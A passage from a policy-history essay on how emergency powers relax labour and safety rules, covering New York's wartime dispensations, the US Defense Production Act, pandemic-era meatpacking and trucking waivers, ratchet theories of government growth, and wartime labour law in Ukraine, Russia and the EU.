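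Frieda S. Miller was by then director of the Women's Bureau, according to the title page of the third part of its *State Labor Laws for Women with Wartime Modifications* (1945). Earlier in the war, she had been New York's Industrial Commissioner. JTA's *Simplification of Employment Procedure for Aliens Asked by N Y State Commissioner* reports that in that post she urged the federal government to make it easier for aliens to get permission to work in war plants. Many employers refused to hire them because the procedure was so long, or would not attempt it. A simpler procedure would have given factories more workers without changing the limits on hours.

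### Accidents and absence

According to Wrabetz, the United States lost more than 263 million working days to industrial accidents in 1942. At 300 days a year, that is a year's work for nearly 900,000 people. He thought accidents interfered with the labour supply more than any other single cause.

The figure can't show how many accidents happened because states relaxed their rules, since factories were also hiring millions of beginners and installing unfamiliar machines. Wrabetz blamed human failure for 85 to 90 per cent of accidents. He asked for more training and supervision, and for enough inspectors to visit every plant at least once a year. His request suggests that many plants went longer than a year without a visit. Inspectors who came so rarely would have struggled to tell whether a firm was keeping to the terms of its dispensation.

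Absence rates show the effect of long weeks more clearly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published figures from a large war plant where most departments worked six days a week and some worked seven. About 7 per cent of its workers were absent on an average day. The plant then cut most departments to five days and, at almost the same time, barred workers from weekend overtime unless they could account for any absence during the previous week. Over the next three months, absence fell to 4.2 per cent. When most departments went back to six days, the attendance rule stayed in force, but absence rose above 6 per cent within two months.

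The rule applied both when absence was low and when it rose again, so the length of the week probably mattered. But this was one plant, and the season or the mix of workers could have changed too. The lower absence did not make up for the lost day. A hundred people supply 558 days of work in a six-day week with 7 per cent absent, but 479 in a five-day week with 4.2 per cent absent. The shorter week would have raised output only if people also worked about a sixth faster, as Vernon's fuse turners had done.

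By 1943 the average working week in American manufacturing was about eight hours longer than before the war. Employers and government agencies thought it had reached the maximum for efficient production, so officials in New York and elsewhere had little reason to authorise much longer hours.

### What came back, and what New York revived in 1951

New York ended all dispensations for minors on 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender, and the rest on 31 October. According to the New York State Archives, none of the changes became permanent. New York is one of the clearest cases of a wartime exemption that ended with the war, even though it had spread well beyond arms production. Each dispensation needed renewal after six months, so officials could end the scheme without taking a permanent right away from anyone.

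As in Britain, plants could keep some wartime changes, such as a second shift, as long as they stayed within the restored limits. States that had suspended their rules for everyone had no individual permits to let lapse, so restoring the rules there depended on an expiry date or a further decision.

New York revived the dispensing power six years later through its Defense Emergency Act of 1951, passed during the Korean War, when legislators feared an atomic attack. The central clause, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Dispensing power* (1951), authorises the Industrial Commissioner to release employers from requirements that "prevent or interfere with maximum possible production in defense work". The commissioner can permit seven-day operation and multiple shifts, and waive other rules on hours, equipment, conditions of employment and who may do which work.

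The 1951 Act covered fewer employers than the wartime scheme at its widest. Counsel Stack's *Definition* (1951) defines "defense work" as non-combatant service connected with making and distributing defence materials on contracts for the armed forces or other agencies. Essential civilian industries without such contracts were no longer eligible.

Legislators also wrote the conditions for dispensations into the statute. Under the New York State Senate's *Legislative standards and limits of dispensing power* (1951), employers cannot get a dispensation for workers under 16, and a dispensation cannot last more than six months unless the commissioner reconsiders the whole case. Employers are ineligible if they could keep up production by hiring available workers or reorganising. Each dispensation must safeguard workers' health and welfare. The New York State Senate's *Application for dispensation*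 (1951) keeps the provisional one-month dispensation from 1942 and lets the commissioner revoke any dispensation that is no longer necessary.

The power itself has a less definite end than the grants made under it. In Justia's text of the *New York State Defense Emergency Act* (1951), the "defense emergency" lasts until the termination of the national emergency that Truman proclaimed on 16 December 1950. New York had tied its power to a federal proclamation, much as Roosevelt had tied his suspensions of the eight-hour law to proclamations of 1939 and 1941. The state senate still publishes the Act among New York's laws, but whether a commissioner could use the power today depends on the legal status of Truman's emergency.

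The Act's wording is broad enough to affect later rules. It defines "law" to include regulations, local ordinances and common law rules, and it does not limit the power to waive rules on equipment and conditions of employment to those that existed in 1951. By inference, if New York required a human to review an AI system's decision to dismiss someone, a defence contractor might seek a waiver under the Act. Legislators who wanted the requirement to hold in wartime would have to check older laws for powers to waive it, as well as the exemptions in their own legislation.

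## Standing emergency powers after 1950 and the debate over whether they last

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) to supply the Korean War, three months before Truman proclaimed the emergency that New York's 1951 law relied on. Congress gave most of the Act an expiry date and has repeatedly postponed it since. The Act is now the main American statute for directing industry in a crisis, so it is a good test of whether emergency powers outlast emergencies. It is less useful for judging whether employers escape labour law, because most of it sets out firms' obligations to the government and very little of it exempts them from other rules.

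### What the Act lets a president do

*Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the three titles still in force. Title I lets the president require a firm to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. For example, if a maker of electrical transformers with a full order book receives a priority order for an army base, it must build the army's transformers first, even if a private utility ordered earlier. The government can extend the priority to the firm's contracts with its own suppliers. Wilful refusal is a crime, although the regulations allow some practical exceptions.

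Title I also lets a president decide how to allocate materials, services and facilities. A priority order requires a supplier to serve one customer before others, while an allocation order could reserve part of a whole industry's output.

Title III of the Defense Production Act offers firms financial help to expand production, including loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments. For most of this help, the president must first find that the product is essential to national defence, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the aid is the most cost-effective way to get it. Congress must also approve spending above $50 million on any one shortfall. A president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortage, as Trump did for petroleum, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section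 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from firms, by subpoena if necessary. Joe Biden used this power in October 2023 to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending that use of the power after about fifteen months.

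### Why a priority order does not suspend labour law

The priority power applies to contracts "other than contracts of employment", so a president can use it to make a factory put the army's order first but not to make anyone work there. The three titles also contain no general power to set aside other statutes, like the one British ministers had from 1939. A firm with an urgent military order still has to pay overtime and guard its machines. The original Act also had a title on labour disputes, which forbade any action under that title that was inconsistent with the Fair Labor Standards Act or other federal labour standards.

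Section 707 of the DPA is one of two partial exceptions. It protects people from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the DPA. This gives a firm facing lawsuits a reason to want an order, or at least to claim that it had one.

The other exception concerns competition law. Firms that join a government-approved "voluntary agreement" gain a defence if their cooperation would otherwise break antitrust or contract law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump invoked this part of the Act in June 2026, during the war with Iran, so that arms makers could work together on supply problems. This does release firms from a civilian rule, but one that protects customers and competitors rather than workers.

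A priority order can still put indirect pressure on labour standards. A manager with a fixed delivery date has more reason to schedule long shifts, and federal law lets most adults work any number of hours if the employer pays the overtime premium.

### Temporary powers, renewed more than fifty times

The 1950 Act had seven titles. In 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recount, Congress let four of them expire:

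| Title | Power that lapsed in 1953 |
|---|---|
| II | Requisitioning property |
| IV | Setting ceilings on prices and wages |
| V | Settling labour disputes |
| VI | Controlling consumer and real estate credit |

These were some of the Act's most intrusive powers, and Congress let them expire as the fighting in Korea ended. It revived one in 1970 by attaching a new power over prices and wages to a bill renewing the DPA. Richard Nixon used that power to freeze both in August 1971, and it lapsed in 1974.

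The remaining titles have survived through repeated renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every seventeen months. Some lasted five or six years and others only a few months. It also lists two lapses in the past 40 years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991, spanning the Gulf War, and Congress later authorised the Act retroactively to cover the gap. The second ran from October to November 2025, during a government shutdown.

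Neither lapse looks like a decision to give up the powers. Congress missed the 2025 deadline and then restored the Act in the law that ended the shutdown. Since then it has relied on short extensions.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Missed the date, then renewed the Act in November |
| 30 January 2026 | Extended it in December 2025, in the annual defence policy act |
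| 30 September 2026 | Extended it in September, in a stopgap spending act |
| 11 December 2026 | Had not settled a further extension by mid-November |

The DPA therefore did not lapse again on 30 September 2026. The clause that extended it, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), only replaces one date with another. It sits between an extension of overseas food aid and another concerning fees for regulating toxic chemicals, in a bill that was originally about trade with Africa. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions transport and veterans' programmes but not the DPA.

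A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators reconsider a power, but they can hardly do so when its renewal is one line in a bill that keeps the government open. The power could be renewed this way again at the December deadline. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecasts either a large year-end package or another temporary extension of expiring programmes. The annual defence policy bill, which included the December 2025 renewal, faced an uncertain future after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

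Congress could renew the Defense Production Act more deliberately. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and let presidents use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The new condition may restrict presidents less than it appears to, because they can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

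A few provisions of the DPA never expire, including the protection from liability, the rules on voluntary agreements and a clause that forbids wage or price controls under the Act without a joint resolution of Congress. So if the rest of the Act lapsed in December, the arms makers' agreement and the limit on wage and price controls could continue.

### How "national defense" widened

Most of these powers depend on the phrase "national defense". In 1950 it covered the armed forces, the atomic energy programme, other agencies substantially concerned with defence, and military aid to allies. Congress later added activities that had less and less to do with fighting.

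| Year | Addition or related change |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Space programmes |
| 1980 | Energy designated a "strategic and critical material" |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness, including for natural disasters |
| 2003 | Protecting and restoring critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and help with critical infrastructure abroad |
| 2026 (proposed) | More emphasis on public health events |

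The 1980 change gave energy a special status under the Act but did not itself rewrite the definition. Early versions of the definition mentioned only atomic energy, while the current one also covers energy production in general.

Presidents have used the Act broadly. After the hurricanes of 2017, the federal disaster agency placed 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, for work such as building housing and restoring electricity. In April 2020 the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. In 2022 Biden invoked the Act to relieve a shortage of infant formula. Title III has since supported clean energy under Biden and fossil fuels under Trump. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic.

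Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties now subsidise favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Amendments to the Act have widened the definition, as he says, but its use has grown less steadily. Levin found no apparent use of Title III from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The Defense Department later reported four active projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Congress provided about $952 million for the Act's main fund in the 2010s, but at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act from fiscal year 2020 to August 2026, most of it for the pandemic.

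A military exemption that relies on another law's definition can widen without anyone amending the exemption. If a limit on AI delegation exempted work for "national defense" as the Defense Production Act defines it, power companies and firms that repair infrastructure after storms could claim the exemption in peacetime. Every later addition to the definition would exempt more firms.

### The meatpacking order of April 2020

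The pandemic tested these powers in an emergency that wasn't a war. By late April 2020 the virus had spread through large slaughterhouses, where people worked shoulder to shoulder. Several had closed, some under pressure from local health officials. At the lowest point, weekly slaughter of cattle and pigs was more than a third lower than a year earlier.

On 28 April Trump signed Executive Order 13917. He found that meat and poultry were scarce and critical materials under Title I, and delegated his priority and allocation powers over them to the Secretary of Agriculture. The secretary was to keep processors open in line with safety guidance that two federal agencies had issued two days earlier. The order had no end date.

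Trump's order told the agriculture secretary to act, and the secretary wrote letters to companies and governors instead of issuing compulsory orders to meatpacking plants. News reports nonetheless often said that Trump had ordered the plants to stay open. When the families of dead workers sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had been acting under federal direction. Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument in 2021 and 2022, finding that the government had encouraged Tyson to keep working but had not directed it to.

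The order did not suspend any safety law either. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could still inspect and fine the plants. But on the same day, the Labor Department announced that OSHA would use its discretion in favour of employers who tried in good faith to follow the guidance. The department also said it would consider supporting these employers if workers sued them. Much of the guidance recommended measures only where feasible, so a plant could comply without spacing its workers far apart.

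This was closer to non-enforcement than to an exemption. The Labor Department's inspector general later reported that OSHA received 15 per cent more complaints between February and October 2020 than a year earlier but carried out half as many inspections. Those figures cover every industry, and inspectors had their own reasons to avoid crowded workplaces. In September OSHA fined Smithfield Foods $13,494, the maximum for the violation, over a plant in South Dakota where nearly 1,300 workers had caught the virus and four had died.

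A House subcommittee counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at the five largest meat companies in the pandemic's first year. Many came before the order and others would have happened anyway, so the total doesn't measure the order's effect. The subcommittee also found that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed order and that the industry had lobbied the White House to issue a similar one. The companies wanted protection from local health departments and from liability, and an order under the DPA seemed likely to give them both.

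### Truck drivers' hours, 2020–2022

American law normally lets truck drivers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, after 10 hours off duty, and also sets weekly limits. On 13 March 2020, the day Trump declared a national emergency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration suspended these limits for emergency freight. It acted under its own regulations and did not need the Defense Production Act. The agency had granted regional relief after many storms, but never before for the whole country.

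The suspension depended on what a driver was carrying, so the same driver might be exempt one day and not the next. It covered medical supplies, disinfectant and food needed to restock shops urgently, among other goods. Routine deliveries didn't qualify, and a firm couldn't escape the limits by adding a token box of masks to an ordinary load. Rules on licences and on drug and alcohol testing stayed in force. Employers had to give at least ten hours off to any driver who told them he needed immediate rest.

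The agency expanded the list of goods within days and extended the suspension in April and May. In June 2020 it dropped food and several other categories, but later restored groceries and added vaccines and fuel. It kept renewing the relief, usually for one to three months at a time. From September 2021, carriers that used the relief had to report their use every month. The last extension ran out in mid-October 2022, about two years and seven months after the suspension began.

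The exemption lasted a long time for an emergency measure, and shops had stopped running out of basic goods well before it ended. But it ended before the federal public health emergency, which continued until May 2023, and most freight did not qualify for it, at least on paper. By those measures the exemption did not replace the rule, although roadside inspectors must have found it hard to tell an urgent grocery delivery from a routine one.

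The agency did more than restore the old position. In October 2023 it cut the automatic relief that follows a regional emergency from 30 days to 14, and limited it to rules on hours of work. The relief had previously lifted many other safety rules too. The agency did permanently relax some hours rules in 2020, for example by allowing longer days for local drivers, but it had proposed those changes in August 2019, so the pandemic can't have caused them.

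### Higgs's ratchet, step by step

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers survive in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided a crisis into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government authority over the economy follows some existing trend.
2. The crisis begins, the public demands action, and authority expands quickly.
3. The new controls operate at full strength.
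4. The crisis passes and the government gives up some of its new authority.
5. Authority settles at a level above where the old trend would have taken it.

The name "ratchet" is a little misleading, because a ratchet turns only one way and the theory includes a partial retreat. Suppose authority could be measured, and that it was at 100 before a war and already on course to reach 105 by the end of the decade. If it rises to 150 during the war and falls back to 115, the ratchet effect is 10 points rather than 15, because 5 would have come without the war.

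Higgs attributed the expansion partly to hidden costs. When a government pays for soldiers and steel with taxes, voters can see the cost. If it conscripts the soldiers and caps the price of steel, much of the cost falls on particular people and never appears in the budget, so voters may accept more government than they would knowingly pay for. He also distrusted spending as a measure of government for this reason, since a priority order can reorder a factory's production while costing the Treasury almost nothing.

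Higgs attributed this persistence partly to wartime agencies, which acquire staff and clients who want them to continue, and to courts, which uphold emergency measures that officials can later cite as precedents. He gave most weight to ideology, arguing that people who have lived under controls come to see them as normal, or even credit them with the victory, and object less the next time. In the Depression of the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt's officials revived ideas and agencies from the First World War.

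In September 1916, facing a national rail strike, Congress gave train crews on interstate railways an eight-hour standard day without a cut in pay. Higgs rightly counts this as government growing in an emergency, but it also gave workers a new protection. His theory can therefore predict that a crisis will leave labour law stronger.

### Posner and Vermeule's objections

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticized ratchet theories in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), written during the arguments over civil liberties after the September 2001 attacks. They disputed the claim that courts should resist emergency measures because these become permanent.

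Critics of ratchet theories argued that these theories lack a mechanism. Institutions might be slow to change, but that should slow both the expansion and the contraction of power. A ratchet theory has to explain why power expands easily and contracts with difficulty, and the critics thought its supporters had mostly assumed this asymmetry.

They also pointed out that governments have usually dropped their restrictions on speech and liberty after American wars, and that in some cases later generations, ashamed of what had happened, protected those liberties more strongly. If every emergency had permanently reduced freedom, Americans would have had much less of it in 2003 than in 1800. Where a measure does survive, it may be because people have learned that it works.

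Congress ended many standing emergency powers in the 1970s. Early in that decade, a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies, the oldest from 1933, were still in force and kept about 470 statutory powers available. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the federal powers that rested on those emergencies, effective September 1978. These included powers under Truman's 1950 proclamation, so it is doubtful that New York's commissioner could still rely on it. The Act also made new emergencies expire after a year unless the president renewed them, but presidents were still renewing the Iran emergency of November 1979 forty-five years later.

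These objections weaken some versions of the theory more than others. Higgs offered mechanisms and included a retreat in his model. The return of a civil liberty doesn't refute a claim about economic controls. Higgs's weak point is his baseline. Nobody can observe the path government would have taken without the crisis, so a supporter can nearly always say that authority would otherwise have been lower.

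The DPA fits his pattern fairly well. Congress dropped four titles and kept three, the definition widened, and the government in 2020 had tools that the president lacked in 1949, a peacetime year. But much of the widening came decades after Korea and responded to other concerns, such as energy supply and terrorism. The expansion might be one long ratchet, or several Congresses might each have decided that they wanted the power.

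### More government or different beneficiaries?

Another objection draws on the economist Warren Samuels's *Interrelations between Legal and Economic Processes* (1971), which predates Higgs's book but questions the idea that government simply grows or shrinks. Samuels discussed a Virginia law requiring landowners to cut down red cedars near apple orchards, because the trees carried a disease that ruined the apples. The law seems to intrude on the cedar owners, but without it the state would have been protecting the cedars at the apple growers' expense. Samuels concluded that the state had to choose, and that the useful question was whose interests it protected.

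Samuels's argument applies to working hours. When officials lift a limit on hours, they reduce regulation in the ordinary sense, but the law still enforces the employer's control of the workplace and right to dismiss people who refuse a shift. The argument shows that a single scale of "more" or "less" government leaves out what a wartime exemption does to a worker, though it doesn't show that Higgs was wrong about the growth of federal power.

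Higgs described the growth of government power over firms, but suspending a labour rule reduces that power. The survival of the Defense Production Act and Britain's Regulation 55 is therefore no evidence that a suspended rule would stay suspended.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative increase, so a yearly risk of 4 in 100, for example, would become 7 in 100. The result is consistent with leaders using emergencies to escape constraints. But governments declare emergencies when countries are already in trouble, and the trouble may damage democracy by itself. The study also measured political institutions, so it doesn't show whether governments restored suspended limits on factory workers'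 hours.

### Who gains when a power or a suspension stays

Several groups have clear reasons to keep the Defense Production Act. The Defense Department can get its orders filled first, presidents can act without a new statute, and firms receive loans and guaranteed sales. The burden is spread across taxpayers and customers who may never learn why a delivery was late, so hardly anyone has a strong reason to campaign against renewal.

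Suspending a limit on working hours creates different winners and losers. Employers gain flexibility, but this is worth less once urgent orders stop and overtime becomes an expense, as British firms found in 1944. The losers are workers who share a workplace and know exactly what they have lost. If they are organised and hard to replace, they can demand the rule back, although some will prefer the overtime pay. This may help explain why the releases from hours limits in Britain and New York receded after 1945 while the DPA endured. Slaughterhouse workers in 2020 had less bargaining power, and the companies had more to gain from lasting protection against lawsuits than from a few months of relaxed inspections.

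The power to grant exemptions is a mixed case because it gives officials more discretion while weakening a rule. Officials may want to keep the power for the next emergency even after employers stop applying for exemptions. Britain's Regulation 59 lasted until 1959 in this way, and the truck agency narrowed its emergency power in 2023 but kept it.

The incentives to restore limits on AI delegation could be weaker than they were for limits on working hours. A firm that replaced staff with software during a suspension would presumably keep saving their wages in peacetime, and its former workers would have lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

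## Ukraine, Russia and the European Union since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 led both countries, and later countries that were not fighting, to relax civilian rules. Ukraine's parliament loosened labour law for every employer within three weeks. Russia's parliament gave the government power over working hours at firms that supply the war. Three years later, the European Union (EU) proposed easier permit and chemicals rules for its arms industry to prepare for war and, it hoped, deter one.

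### Ukraine's labour law under martial law

Ukraine's parliament adopted Law No. 2136-IX on 15 March 2022, and it took effect on 24 March. It covers all enterprises, institutions and organisations, whatever their ownership or activity, as well as people who work for private individuals, according to UkraineInvest's *Labor Issues*, a government guide for investors. It overrides ordinary labour law on any point where it sets a rule. The law covered the whole economy from the start and employers did not have to apply, whereas Britain took ten months to move from Crown contracts to "the national interest" and its employers still needed an order.

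Much of this is explained by conditions in March 2022, when Russian troops were outside Kyiv, millions of people had fled, and many firms could not find their own staff. The law let employers hire fixed-term replacements for workers who had left for another region or whose whereabouts were unknown. Employers could also move people to other work without their consent, but only to deal with the effects of fighting or similar threats to life. They had to pay these workers at least their previous average and could not send them to an area of active fighting. Inspectors could hardly have approved each transfer individually.

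The table compares the ordinary rules with the martial-law rules as later amended. Its sources include a summary by the law firm EVERLEGAL, *New Law on Employment During Martial Law* (2022), and a chart by the State Labour Service of Ukraine.

| Matter | Ordinary law | Under martial law |
|---|---|---|
| Normal working week | 40 hours | Up to 60 hours at critical infrastructure |
| Unbroken weekly rest | At least 42 hours | At least 24 hours |
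| Work on public holidays | Restricted | Restrictions suspended |
| Notice of worse pay or conditions | Two months | Any time before the change |
| Dismissal during sick leave or holiday | Barred | Allowed, except during maternity or childcare leave |

Ukraine cut weekly rest to 24 hours, the minimum in the International Labour Organisation's (ILO) conventions on weekly rest. The law also let women do heavy, hazardous and underground work if they consented, unless they were pregnant or had a child under one, according to PwC's *The Law on organisation of labour relations under martial law*.

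The 60-hour week at first applied much more broadly. In March 2022 mind's *Ukraine*, a news report on the bill, described a general increase in the maximum from 40 hours to 60. The later text allows the longer week only at critical infrastructure. This change appears to date from 1 July 2022, when parliament amended the law, according to the Ukrainian human rights ombudsman's guidance on suspended contracts, *Дотримання прав людини під час призупинення дії трудового договору* (2022). If so, Ukraine narrowed its broadest exemption from the hours limit after about four months, while the war was still going on. People entitled to a shorter week, for example because their work is harmful, can work no more than 40 hours even at critical infrastructure. Neither the longer hours nor the shorter rest applies to minors.

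"Critical infrastructure" is still loosely defined. The law gives defence and vital public services as examples and ends the list with "etc.", so the term can cover much of what earlier governments called essential industry. The pay rule also favours employers. Ordinary Ukrainian overtime earns double pay, but when the normal week is lengthened, pay rises only in proportion to hours. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 60 therefore earns 60 hours' pay, instead of the 80 they would earn if the extra 20 hours counted as overtime. American presidents nearly always kept the overtime premium when they suspended the eight-hour law, but Ukraine did not, which removed a check on wasteful overtime.

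Workers at critical infrastructure also have less freedom to refuse. Their employers may deny them any leave except maternity or childcare leave, and they can't quit without the usual two weeks' notice when their lives are in danger, as other employees can. Critical employers can also reserve staff from military call-up, so many men who might be sent to the front if they resigned are in a poor position to object to a 60-hour week. A later law lets defence firms reserve staff for 45 days even if their military registration is out of order, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy signed a law on booking defense industry workers*.

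### Unions and suspended contracts

Ukraine's law weakened the unions, whereas British ministers had bargained with theirs in 1915. Employers may suspend parts of a collective agreement on their own initiative, as the law firm AVELLUM explains in *Labour Rights During Martial Law May Be Limited*. They can also dismiss ordinary union members without negotiating with the union, according to the European Network for Solidarity with Ukraine, which campaigns against the changes. Martial law also bans strikes, so Ukrainian workers could not lawfully walk out as British engineers did in May 1917.

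The same campaigners consider contract suspension one of the law's most dangerous provisions. If the invasion makes it impossible to provide or do the work, an employer can suspend the contract. The worker keeps the job but receives no wages, and the law makes the aggressor state liable for the lost pay. This may be reasonable for a factory under occupation, which has no income to pay wages. But a worker's claim on Russia could take years to produce any money, and an employer elsewhere might use suspension to avoid the cost of redundancy.

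Martial law also gave officials power over employers. A Council of Europe document lists powers to use the capacity and labour of enterprises for defence, whatever their ownership, and to change their working hours. As in Britain in 1939, the government relaxed labour rules and gained power to direct industry at the same time.

### The law on small and medium employers

In July 2022 parliament passed a second law, No. 2434-IX, for employers with no more than 250 staff. It lets such an employer and an employee settle pay, hours, leave and grounds for dismissal in an individual contract instead of under the labour code. Employees of larger firms have the same option if they earn more than eight times the minimum wage. Critics estimated that about 70 per cent of the workforce could lose the code's protection.

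Supporters of the law argued that the 1971 labour code was too rigid for small firms. The law requires the employee's agreement, but a job applicant in a country with mass unemployment has little power to insist on the code. The main union federations asked Volodymyr Zelensky to veto the law, but he signed it in August.

Members of parliament had introduced the bill as a permanent reform in April 2021, ten months before the invasion. ILO specialists criticised that draft for giving workers in small firms weaker protection than other workers. The war probably made the bill easier to pass. It also changed the terms, and the version parliament adopted applies only during martial law.

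Another law from the same month has no such limit. It created contracts without fixed hours, under which an employer calls people in when it has work and must pay them for at least 32 hours a month. At most a tenth of an employer's contracts can be of this kind. Parliament made this change in wartime but by ordinary amendment, so it will not lapse when martial law ends.

### When Ukraine's exemptions end

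Law No. 2136-IX lapses when martial law ends, according to the trade publication Profpressa's *Опубліковано закон про організацію трудових відносин в умовах воєнного стану* (2022). Martial law began with a 30-day term but, after repeated extensions, had not ended four years later. Each extension keeps the labour exemptions in force without a separate vote. Legislators who wanted to keep martial law but end 60-hour weeks would have to amend the labour law itself.

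The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada (2026), which advises Ukraine's parliament, analysed a January 2026 bill that would restore the rules on working hours and rest on public holidays before the war ends, as Britain did with women's hours in 1916.

The government has also worked on a new labour code. A wartime rule copied into the code would outlast martial law, but it is unclear whether any of the main exemptions will be copied. Kyselova (2024), a legal scholar who compared the wartime reforms with ILO standards, argues that restrictions on rights must be reasonable and justified even under martial law. By that standard, a 60-hour week at a power station under missile attack is easier to defend than a small firm's power to contract out of the labour code.

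Ukraine's labour exemptions covered most civilian employment on paper in 2022. Judging their actual reach would require figures on how many people worked 60-hour weeks or had their contracts suspended. Apart from the ordinary amendments, the exemptions have not outlasted the war, but employers and workers have had more than four years to get used to them.

### Russia's special economic measures

On 6 July 2022 Russia's lower house passed the bill that became Federal Law No. 272-FZ, which took effect later that month. The law lets the government introduce "special economic measures" during military operations abroad. JURIST's *Russia Duma tightens domestic economic controls to support war operations* (2022) reports that these include bringing mobilisation capacity back into use, releasing state reserves and requiring overtime. Under a clause quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Come to your senses*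 (2023), the government can set the terms for paid leave and for work beyond normal hours, at night, at weekends and on public holidays.

Officials can use the law without a declaration of war. The Kremlin called the invasion a "special military operation", and legislators wrote the law so that such operations could trigger the power it grants. An explanatory note justified the power by a short-term increase in the need for repairs and weapons, but the power can last as long as the fighting does, and officials can also use it in a later operation.

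It is less clear which firms the law covers. The law firm Lidings points out in *Special economic measures* that the explanatory note referred only to the military-industrial complex, while the adopted wording left it uncertain whether other organisations might be included. Lidings expected each government decision to name the firms concerned. The deputy prime minister, Yury Borisov, told parliament that the state had to "optimise" the work of arms makers and enterprises in their supply chains, according to BusinessLIVE's *Russia moves a step closer to a war economy* (2022).

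The Warsaw research institute OSW argued in *Russia* (2022) that the authorities had gained much the same powers as under general mobilisation. It also thought the law showed that the defence industry could not meet the army's needs without drawing in other industries. The rules on contracts support this reading. State-owned and private companies alike may not refuse certain state contracts, and the law firm Pepeliaev Group warned drug makers about this change in *New developments in legislation on special economic measures* (2022). The buyer, such as the defence ministry, can also change the volume and price.

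A firm that must accept an order and supply more than it agreed to has an obvious reason to want longer hours from its staff, but a compulsory contract doesn't itself lift the limits on hours. A drug maker that has to supply the army doesn't gain the right to impose night work until the government also applies the labour measures to it.

Russia has since relaxed the ordinary limit on overtime as well. According to Lidings' *New In Employment Law*, a federal law now lets a collective or industry agreement raise the limit from 120 hours a year to 240. The higher limit can apply outside the arms industry and does not depend on a military operation. For someone who works 48 weeks a year, it allows an average of five hours a week instead of two and a half. People working in the most harmful conditions keep the 120-hour limit.

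The war has caused a labour shortage in Russia by drawing men into the army and the arms factories, which may help explain the change. But Lidings does not link the new limit to the war, and employers have other reasons to want more overtime. If the shortage were the cause, the ordinary amendment would be a clearer example of war loosening the rules for civilian industry than the special measures of 2022.

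### Preparing for war in the European Union

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to several laws. Its communication *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) acknowledged that the Union was "not at war" but argued that rules written in peacetime were slowing the arms production needed to deter Russia by 2030. The package included three legislative proposals, one on permits, one on chemicals and defence funding, and one on procurement and the movement of defence goods within the EU.

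The permit law covers building, expanding or converting a facility for a "defence readiness project". The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Acceleration of permit-granting for defence readiness projects* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. The firm applies through a single contact point, which has 14 working days to check that the application is complete. The firm must already have supplied its part of any environmental assessment.
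2. The authorities then have 42 working days to decide. They can extend this for exceptional projects, including those that pose unusual risks to workers, but the total cannot exceed 102 working days.
3. If the authorities miss the deadline, the firm has its permits. The contact point then has eight working days to tell the firm what conditions apply.

A country can pass a law to block this silent approval in individual cases, but its officials must produce evidence of a grave risk to human health or national security. People affected by a silent approval can challenge it. The procedure leaves environmental and safety standards in force, and the law requires governments to staff the offices adequately. But in practice, an authority that can't finish its checks may now let a project go ahead, whereas previously the firm would have had to wait. This resembles non-enforcement, except that the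 legislature has openly provided for it.

The law can benefit many firms besides arms makers, because its definition of the defence industry includes companies that research or supply defence-related products or provide services directly related to them. Each government decides which projects qualify. "Readiness" means being prepared for a crisis, which the 2009 directive defines to include a harmful event "deemed to be impending", so a government doesn't have to wait for an attack. The law has no expiry date, even though the package's goal is readiness by 2030. The Commission must evaluate the law by the end of 2028 and every four years after that.

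REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, used to let governments grant defence exemptions only "in specific cases for certain substances". The new version, in the Council of the EU's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* (2026), drops that restriction and requires only that an exemption be "necessary in the interests of defence". The rules on labelling chemicals and on biocides (products such as disinfectants and preservatives) change in similar ways. These rules protect people who handle dangerous substances at work, so a wider exemption could reduce their protection without any change to labour law.

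Parliament's committees had wanted a stricter test that allowed exemptions only where "demonstrably necessary and proportionate", according to the European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*. The final article omits both "demonstrably" and "proportionate", although the preamble calls for exemptions only where governments can justify them as necessary.

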